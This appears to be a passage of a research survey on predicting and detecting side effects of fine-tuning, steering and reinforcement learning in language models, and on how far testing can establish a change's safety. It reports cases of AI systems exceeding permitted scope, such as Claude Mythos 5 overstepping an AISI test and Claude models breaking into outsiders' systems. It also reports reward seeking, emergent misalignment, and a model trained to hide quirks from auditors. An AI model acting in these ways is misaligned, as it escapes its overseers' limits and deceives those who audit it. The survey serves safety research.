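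The method's main advantage is speed. For the panda dataset, it took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. Developers who have the computing time to fine-tune a copy of the model and test it will learn more that way. The faster forecast makes more sense when they have many candidate datasets and need to decide which to examine first.

Activations can also help predict which questions a misaligned model will answer badly. The researchers behind *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* recorded a model's activations on hundreds of test questions before narrow fine-tuning. They measured how strongly the activations aᵢ for each question pointed along 150 random directions dⱼ:

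xᵢⱼ = (aᵢ · dⱼ)²

They then fitted a formula that used these numbers to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answer to each question would be. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. Its typical error was 11% to 29% smaller than the error from predicting the average score for every question.

This is only partly a forecast, because fitting the formula requires scores from the fine-tuned model. A developer could use the formula to choose further test questions after scoring the model on some, but not to decide whether to train it. Still, the result shows that the original model's activations contain information about where misalignment will appear.

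### Following the gradient

In principle, developers can calculate a side effect before training, using the formula for how a training step changes another behaviour, ΔB ≈ −η ∇L · ∇B. But the formula describes only one small step, and both gradients change as the weights do.

Ye and colleagues used a related calculation to create some of their datasets. They trained a model to write examples that would make another model more likely to give target answers after a single step of fine-tuning. This one-step measure kept improving for all eight behaviours, but the effect of full fine-tuning did not. For a preference for academic careers, that effect peaked at a score of 0.163 and had fallen to 0.077 by the hundredth step, although the peak is probably somewhat overstated.

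This was a hard test of the one-step measure, because training a model to maximise any imperfect measure tends to exploit the measure's flaws. Developers who used the calculation only to check existing data might get better results. Even so, a forecast for one step can be a poor guide to the thousands of steps in a real training run.

### Side effects of steering

Adding a vector to a model's activations can itself be the change that a developer wants to make. In activation steering, the software does this while the model runs, for example to make its answers more concise, and the weights stay the same. The formula is

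h′ = h + α · n · v

where h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the steering vector, α is the strength, and n adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer. To find v, researchers usually record activations on prompts that encourage a behaviour and prompts that discourage it, then take the difference between the averages.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering three open models towards one behaviour affected 66 others. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect. The typical side effect moved a behaviour by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Many of the effects followed a single pattern, in which the model elaborated more on everything or became terser.

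Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. The angle can't predict which effects will depend on the direction of steering, because it is the same from A to B as from B to A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity to the vector for refusing requests also failed to predict the effect on refusals, so low similarity is not evidence that a steering vector is safe.

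Ong and colleagues proposed a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently:

predicted effect of i on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i. W is a grid of numbers that estimates how a change in activations at the steered layer will change the activations a few layers later. The vector rⱼ is a probe, which estimates from the later activations how strongly the model is showing behaviour j. The researchers fitted W and the probes to 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model.

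A small example shows what W adds. Suppose that vᵢ = (1, 0) and rⱼ = (0, 1). Their product is 0, so a direct comparison predicts no side effect. But if the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.6, −0.8), then

(0.6 × 0) + (−0.8 × 1) = −0.8

and the forecast is that steering towards i will suppress j.

The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

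The formula was less useful for predicting the size of side effects. It does not give a calibrated number, and the largest effects were better identified by a simpler rule, which ranks behaviours by how much they change on average when someone steers the model towards other things. Some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever the steering target, so a developer who has steered a model many times already knows roughly where to look. The rule cannot be used on a model that nobody has steered before, whereas the formula needs only the model's ordinary answers.

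Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers replaced W vᵢ with the real change in activations, the forecasts improved only a little in some tests and not at all in others. They evaluated only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that had reliable probes, so forecasts for the rest are presumably worse. Another language model produced all the behaviour scores. A second model largely agreed with those scores, but human ratings reproduced their ordering for only four of the 15 behaviours checked.

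### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from, so a forecaster has to work out which traits of those answers will earn more reward. Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for this, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers report that it held up in experiments with different training pipelines and models.

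A minimal model with one trait illustrates what a training pressure is. Let p be the share of answers that have the trait, R₁ the average reward for answers with it, and R₀ the average reward for answers without it. If training can change only the trait's log-odds θ, and follows the slope of the average reward, each step changes θ by

Δθ = η · p(1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

The trait spreads if R₁ is higher than R₀. A developer can estimate both before training by generating some answers and scoring them. OpenAI made much the same comparison when it found that its Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, but by then the habit had spread.

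The trait spreads at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that already have it. This is 0.25 at p = 50% but only about 0.001 at p = 0.1%, so the trait spreads about 250 times more slowly when it is that rare. A rare trait can therefore grow unnoticed for a long time and then spread quickly. It is also difficult to measure beforehand, because at 0.1%, only about ten of 10,000 answers would have it. In a real model, a trait can also spread without being rewarded, if it depends on the same weights as a trait that is.

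The framework of van der Weij and colleagues also predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. Suppose a model gets 10,000 updates in a single programming environment. All of them can reinforce a trick that works only there, as well as a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the developer spreads the updates evenly over 100 environments, only 100 can reinforce each local trick, but all 10,000 can still reinforce the general habit.

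An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Even a strategy that was very unlikely at the start could dominate after training if the training was varied enough. Each time the strategy's starting probability fell by a factor of ten, the variety needed for it to dominate rose by a roughly constant factor.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In an experiment published in July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in variety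 or length, so the result does not refute the framework. It does show that reinforcement learning does not always make a model seek reward, so a useful forecast would have to predict when it will.

Training runs can also differ too much for their average to be a good guide to any single run. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model was rewarded according to its own ratings of its answers. Across 60 runs with different random seeds, some copies came to claim human-like feelings, while others declared love for the universe, wrote hyphenated gibberish or gave themselves top marks. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and an ordinary reward would probably keep the runs closer together, because a model that sets its own reward has unusual freedom to drift.

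### Effects nobody thought to ask about

Most of these methods require someone to name a behaviour first. The Transluce study used a list of eight, a probe is built to detect a particular behaviour, and the reward comparison counts a chosen trait. A developer with a new dataset has no such list, or has one that omits the behaviour that will matter.

Ye and colleagues also tested forecasts without a list. Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and named up to four changes it expected from fine-tuning. Another copy of the model then judged how well the best prediction matched the intended effect.

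| Best of the four guesses | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Full match | 19% |
| Partial match | 37% |
| Weak or ambiguous match | 25% |
| No match | 19% |

At least one guess was partly right for more than half the datasets. These results probably understate the guesses' accuracy in one respect, because some of the other guesses described real but unintended effects. In a sample of 540 datasets from the second release, counting those effects lowered the share of datasets with no matching guess from 9% to 2%. But the judge knew the intended effect and could pick out the best guess, whereas a developer would have to test all four.

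Screening real training data is even harder, because most datasets may have no side effect worth worrying about. In the multiple-choice test, every dataset had an effect, and the models could not answer "none of the above". Ye and colleagues had dropped that option after the models chose it too often in an early trial. The test therefore measured whether a forecaster could identify a dataset's effect, but not whether it could recognize that a dataset had none.

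False alarms from a fairly accurate screen can create a lot of extra work. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 datasets have a serious side effect, and that a screen catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 12 harmful datasets and 49 harmless ones, so about four in five warnings are false, and it misses eight harmful datasets. Screening would still reduce the number of datasets to investigate from 1,000 to 61, which might be few enough to test by fine-tuning a small model on each.

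Even those tests would find only the behaviours they measured. When Ye and colleagues tested the 540 datasets for 18 behaviours instead of only the intended one, 96% of those that still had their intended effect also had at least one other effect, and the average was four. They advise anyone using the collection to treat a dataset's other effects as unknown rather than absent.

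## What can interpretability show about a change?

After fine-tuning, a developer can compare the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, as well as their answers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, call this model diffing. Because the comparison does not have to start from a list of behaviours, it might reveal side effects that nobody thought to test for. So far it has worked best on models that researchers altered on purpose, when they already knew what the comparison should find.

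### Probes, autoencoders and crosscoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for deception, for example, they record activations a during honest and deceptive answers. They then fit a row of numbers w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

is close to 1 for deceptive answers and close to 0 for honest ones. If the probe works on new answers, the activations contain information that separates the two kinds. The model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of research between 2016 and 2019 in which probes found a great deal of grammatical information in language models, and they urge care about what its presence proves. Researchers also have to decide what to probe for, so probes are little help with a change that nobody suspects.

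A sparse autoencoder produces candidate features without being given a list of concepts. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ, and approximates each row of activations as a sum of a few of them:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

For any one token, nearly all the z values are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that give it the highest z, or have a language model do so. A label such as "sarcasm" is therefore a guess based on examples.

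A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a direction in the original model and another in the fine-tuned one, and the lengths of the two show which model the feature matters to:

R = ‖d(tuned)‖ / (‖d(tuned)‖ + ‖d(original)‖)

An R of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models. If its direction has a length of 3 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the original, R is 0.75, so fine-tuning may have strengthened the feature.

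### Testing for causes

A feature that becomes more active after fine-tuning may be correlated with the new behaviour without causing it. A "danger" feature, for instance, might be more active because the model is now writing dangerous advice. To test whether a feature causes a behaviour, researchers change the activations while the model runs. If steering the original model towards the feature produces the behaviour, the feature is sufficient for it. If removing the feature from the fine-tuned model stops the behaviour, the feature is necessary for it.

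Researchers can also undo only the part of a feature that fine-tuning changed. Let u be a direction of length 1, a the fine-tuned model's activations, and a₀ the original model's activations on the same text. The software replaces a with

a′ = a − (a · u)u + (a₀ · u)u

If a · u is 5 and a₀ · u is 2, this subtracts 3u and leaves everything else alone.

Interventions can mislead too. Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction makes a model incoherent, so careful studies limit the share of incoherent answers and compare the results with those from random features. A feature that can produce a behaviour may not be the one through which training produced it. If two features can each produce the behaviour, removing only one may not stop it.

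### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used these methods to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They then ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They steered the model with each of these features and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

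The most effective feature responded to toxic remarks by morally questionable characters, and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that asked the model to play a role. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

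This fits Owain Evans's suggestion that fine-tuning can change the character a model plays, in this case by strengthening characters from pretraining who would give bad advice. In the two-weight model of bad code, a persona feature would correspond to the weight that affects behaviour in general.

No single evil character explains all the results, however. Steering the model towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it commit more factual errors. Steering it with a sarcasm feature did produce errors. No single feature produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

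OpenAI also found signs of personas when it used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for insecure code or wrong advice. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as something other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so OpenAI's researchers suspect that the training drew on a character the model could already represent.

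The toxic persona feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat for rewards, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The feature's activity alone is not enough to tell whether this was an early sign of misalignment that the test missed or a false alarm.

Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of these could realign the misaligned models. Many of the features that did this best had only a limited ability to misalign the original model when the researchers suppressed them.

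### The same test in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models with a better comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes that come from the subject alone. The good advice almost never caused misalignment, while the harmful advice led to misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

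The strongest feature was in Gemma 3 27B and responded to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering the well-behaved copy towards it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The 62% was the highest rate from testing about 30 candidate features at several strengths, on only eight questions, so it probably overstates the effect a little. The model also sometimes added that its cruel suggestions were hypothetical.

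The researchers chose candidates by reading the labels of the 200 features that shifted most. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same 200.

| Model | Misalignment, chosen features | Misalignment, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |

The averages for the chosen features are low because only about a fifth of the candidates across all the models caused misalignment. Still, steering in general clearly did not cause misalignment. The size of the shift in a feature's activity did not predict how strongly the feature affected behaviour, so a developer who simply read the top of the list would have a poor chance of finding the cause. Most of the 200 features had no obvious connection with misalignment.

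Steering Gemma 2 away from one feature, which produced megalomaniac declarations, also cut misalignment to about 1% after all three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. But steering Gemma 2 and Qwen away from the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably remove it. So although those features can cause misalignment, fine-tuning may have caused it in some other way.

### Tracing features to training data

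If persona features exist before fine-tuning, they presumably come from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that caused misalignment. Stories about villains, domination and harmful plans came up repeatedly. The researchers used documents from an open collection because the developers of the four models have not disclosed their training data.

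A match of this kind is a correlation. It shows which texts activate a feature in the finished model, but not whether those texts created it. To establish that, researchers would have to pretrain a model without them.

The researchers tested whether the documents could cause misalignment directly. Fine-tuning on the human-written text did not reliably do so. When a language model turned the same content into questions and answers, fine-tuning on those changed the models' behaviour, even in models other than the one used to find the documents. The dark subject matter was therefore not enough, and a model may learn about villains from a story without learning to answer users like one. The question-and-answer form, the AI-written phrasing, or both must matter.

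This complicates preventing misalignment by filtering pretraining data, because removing every document that activates a villain feature would delete a lot of fiction, most of which may do no harm by itself.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, extended this account to AI assistants in general. It describes a language model as something like an author who can write many characters. Pretraining teaches the model the characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what a training example will do, a developer should ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its prompt.

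The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of an explanation in the light of evidence:

P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) × P(answers | character)

Suppose a malicious character starts out 1,000 times less likely than a careful one. The careful character writes insecure code by mistake 5% of the time, and the malicious one writes it 50% of the time. Each insecure answer makes the malicious character ten times more likely relative to the careful one, so after three such answers the two are equally likely. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, and the answers would not be evidence for either character. This is how Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting. Real training adjusts weights step by step and need not follow this arithmetic exactly.

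In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues identified persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these vectors to the activations produces the trait. System prompts and training data can both shift a model's activations along these directions, which suggests that fine-tuning can work much like an instruction to play a part. The "evil" vector breaks down into features for manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which activate on examples of these in pretraining text.

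Related work found an "Assistant axis", with helpful, professional characters near one end. Steering a model towards the other end appears to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant. The axis already exists in pretrained models, so post-training did not create it.

Marks and colleagues point out a possible bias in this evidence. Features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers will mostly find the surviving features and overestimate how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from familiar characters.

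The theory is also flexible enough to fit awkward cases. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Few human characters would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was combining contradictory ideas about the Assistant, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. They may be right, but a theory that can explain this answer afterwards would not necessarily have predicted it. Marks and colleagues also say they are unsure how complete their account is.

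### Subliminal learning as a steering vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more precise explanation of how a liking for cats can pass through lists of numbers. They measured how the instruction to love cats shifted the teacher's activations, and how training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's:

v(teacher) = average of [a(original model, cat prompt) − a(original model, neutral prompt)]

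v(student) = average of [a(student, neutral prompt) − a(original model, neutral prompt)]

As training progressed, the direction of the student's shift grew closer to that of the teacher's. In students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. Similarity is only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened on both vectors.

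| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Steer the original model with the student's vector | It expresses the preference much more often |
| Undo the student's shift along its own vector | More than half of the effect disappears |
| Remove the teacher's vector while it writes numbers | New students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Steer a teacher with its vector instead of prompting it | New students still acquire some of the preference |

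The vector therefore causes much but not all of the effect. The vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it chooses, so a student can match the numbers by learning the vector. A different model represents cats in a different direction, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between models.

The explanation also accounts for some of the failures. Blank and colleagues compared 16 animals and found that students tended to learn a preference for the same animals that steering could make Qwen2.5-7B prefer, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to prefer them either. Peacocks were an exception, since steering worked well but students learned the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

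Student models learned even random vectors, but showed no recognisable trait as a result. Training can therefore directly change a model's activations without causing any side effect that a user would notice.

The training method mattered too. The numbers pushed the student's activations towards the teacher's vector weakly but consistently. Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, let these small pushes add up. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweighed them. Like Nief and colleagues, Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they fine-tuned all the weights. They cannot fully explain why the algorithm matters so much.

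### Identifying an unknown change

In the persona studies, researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. A developer checking for side effects has a harder task, because any behaviour could have changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues simulated this with 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Some had learned false facts, and others had learned to give bad advice, to love cats or to keep a word secret.

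The method doesn't need any of the fine-tuning data. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then found which words this average difference corresponded to. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning. One model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When they steered it this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended tripling the risk to make returns.

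An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had recognised the broad subject.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Results from activations, and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Results from activations, and no questions | 82% | 24% |
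| No results from activations, and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These results are impressive, but Minder and colleagues warn that the test models were artificially easy to interpret. Every fine-tuning example for a given model had the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by always leaning towards that subject, even at the start of an unrelated web page. When the researchers removed this constant shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested also did better on ordinary text, which is a sign that they had been overfitted.

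The traces were weaker when the fine-tuning data was more varied. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly reduced them. When the researchers mixed the two in equal numbers, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, which left less to find. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how often the method would catch a side effect of normal post-training.

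Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results on mixed data by comparing the scores that the two versions give each possible next token:

Δ = z(tuned) − z(original)

A typical analysis covers the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. It records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts which tokens appear most often. This can reveal changes that don't show up in the model's answers, because a token's score can rise without the model ever choosing it. The method surfaced more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data, and it also helped an agent more.

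Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden quirks. Its developers had trained it to do things like add chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, then to hide these quirks. One pass over ordinary text turned up words related to at least a third of the quirks, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The researchers had the list of quirks when they matched the words to them. An auditor without the list could use a word such as "population" or "math" as a clue, but would still have to work out how it relates to the model's behaviour. Some quirks appeared only with other texts, such as one about colour words in Spanish answers, which required Spanish or multilingual text.

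### A crosscoder for small differences

Ordinary crosscoders are poorly suited to small changes. Their training rewards them for reconstructing all the activations of both models, and after narrow fine-tuning the two models still have most of their features in common. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a term to the loss:

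L(difference) = ‖(a(tuned) − a(original)) − (D(tuned) − D(original))z‖²

Each D contains the directions for one model, and z measures how active each feature is. The term is large when the dictionary fails to reproduce what changed.

The researchers tested the method on ten models much like those of Minder and colleagues. For each, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version and checked them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most. They found a feature that explained the change for each of the ten models, compared with six of the ten using the best older crosscoder. When they compared two identical copies of Llama, every reserved feature had an R between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

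The result was weakest for the model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers. Steering the original model towards the feature increased its preference for dogs and elephants as well as cats. All ten models had undergone narrow fine-tuning, so the perfect score may not carry over to ordinary post-training any better than the 91% does.

### Comparing answers instead

Comparing what two models write may be enough to show how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped the descriptions into general claims. In the other, a separate "reader" model processed the answers, and a sparse autoencoder identified features more common in one model's text.

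The researchers tested the claims on 500 new prompts. The two methods were about equally accurate in all three comparisons, but the language model's claims were easier to use. One was that a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, while the autoencoder's claims were about vertical bars and hyphens. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented. For a model trained on risky financial advice, only the language model's claims included the drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

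Looking inside models may still be useful, because neither method used the activations of the models being compared. The autoencoder analysed the text of their answers instead. Both methods also missed the main change in a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly ever appeared in its answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the change. Comparing answers is an easy first step, but it cannot detect a change that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

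### What the tools leave out

A sparse autoencoder or crosscoder reproduces activations only approximately. Researchers measure the quality of the copy as the share of variance it explains:

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama with Qwen using crosscoders that explained 81.7% of the variance in the models' activations. The remaining 18.3% may be mostly noise, or it may contain something that affects behaviour. A small change to a model can easily be smaller than the part the crosscoders leave out.

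The features a crosscoder finds also depend on its settings and random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder several times, varying both. A feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in every run. A feature in Llama for the belief that America is exceptional appeared in four of five runs. Narrower features, on subjects such as Taiwan, appeared in two or three. A developer who trains only one crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference between the models.

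Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, then checking the results with steering and other tests. Using it this way, they found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Steering the model towards this feature made it refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

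An explanation may also stop being accurate when the model changes. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work after post-training, but these autoencoders don't include features that post-training creates. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning had shifted the activations in Gemma 3 1B so much that restoring the original values along other directions also disrupted the model. If a feature controlled misalignment in one version of a model, developers therefore need to test it again in the next.

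### Are single neurons readable?

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons often seem to mix unrelated concepts. But some neurons can be understood on their own. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected individual neurons by hand in recurrent networks, an older design for language models. The researchers found some neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had trained them to do so.

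These are selected examples, so they do not show how many neurons are readable. Large transformers may also differ from the networks studied.

If most neurons in a large transformer turned out to be readable, model diffing would be simpler. Neurons are part of the model, so a developer could compare the same neuron before and after fine-tuning without first training a dictionary, which leaves things out and varies with the random seed. The developer would still need to learn how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer, and to intervene on a changed neuron to show that it caused a changed behaviour.

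### Complete understanding or useful tools

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to explain. Barez and colleagues call interpretability work "ambitious" if it seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms and "pragmatic" if it aims at particular safety tasks.

The argument for completeness is strongest when a developer wants to rule something out. A partial tool that finds no harmful change may have missed one, just as some crosscoder runs missed features. Predicting the effect of a change before making it also requires knowing how the parts of a model interact, which a list of important features does not show. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

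The argument for partial tools is that developers can check the clues they get. They can easily test a suspicious word or feature with a few prompts or a steering experiment, and a false lead wastes some time but need not mislead them. Steering has already reduced misalignment to almost nothing in some models that nobody fully understands. There is no complete explanation of a large language model, and researchers would have to check one again after every update.

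Partial interpretability tools have the better record for diagnosing a change that has already happened. Developers can use them to choose what to test and sometimes to identify a cause, but cannot yet use them to rule out other effects of a small change.

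## What can testing establish about a change?

Developers usually find out what a change does by testing it. A test requires only a set of inputs and a way to judge the outputs, so developers can run one without being able to explain how the model works. But the result strictly applies only to the inputs sampled, the version tested and the behaviour measured. For example, OpenAI's tests of its sycophantic GPT-4o update may all have been accurate, but none of those it used to approve the release measured sycophancy. To draw a broader conclusion from a test, a developer has to assume that users' inputs will resemble the test inputs and that the model will respond to them in the same way.

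### What a clean result means

Suppose that a developer runs a new version 10,000 times and sees no failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The usual way to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible is to set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

If a developer runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most 0.03%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But for a product with 100 million uses a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 300 million trials without a failure, as many as three days of real use.

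Real tests often break the assumptions behind this calculation. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 prompts run 100 times each, and failures depend mainly on the prompt, the developer has effectively tested only 100 cases, and the bound rises to about 3%. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. It checked the monitor against examples that people had found, but still treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

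Failures can also cluster in a few places. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems. The scan found four, or one per 120 million transcripts. This average is a poor guide to risk because all four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four because Anthropic's automated search for relevant transcripts had missed a set with internet access.

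A few test runs can miss even a common failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope of one AISI test in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the test once would have a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who ran it ten times would still have about a 10% chance.

### Telling two versions apart

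Developers more often want to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. Suppose that the old version completes 80% of tasks and the new one 77%. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks needed per version is about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5% when the two versions are equally good. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the drop, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, n is about 2,900.

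With 500 tasks per version, the test would detect the same drop only about a fifth of the time. A drop of around 3%, like the one Anthropic eventually traced to Claude Code's word limits, can therefore go undetected through several rounds of testing. Researchers often skip this kind of calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on testing language models, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

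Giving both versions the same tasks usually makes the comparison cheaper, because tasks that both complete or both fail cancel out. Let b be the share of tasks that only the old version completes, and c the share that only the new one completes. Then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

In every row of the table, the new version is 3 points worse.

| Only the old version succeeds (b) | Only the new version succeeds (c) | Tasks needed |
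|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 440 |
| 6.5% | 3.5% | 870 |
| 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,700 |
| 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,900 |

In the last row, one version's success on a task is unrelated to the other's, so pairing has no advantage. Language models can come close to this because even a harmless rewording of the prompt changes many individual answers. Running each task several times and comparing the averages reduces this noise but makes testing more expensive.

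A decline is also harder to detect on easy tasks. Suppose a change lowers the log-odds of success by 0.2 on every task. On tasks the model completes half the time, its score falls by 5 points, and detecting this takes about 1,600 tasks per version. On tasks it completes 98% of the time, its score falls by only 0.4 points, and detecting this takes about 18,000. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the best models well. Developers who rely on such tests could easily miss a decline on harder work.

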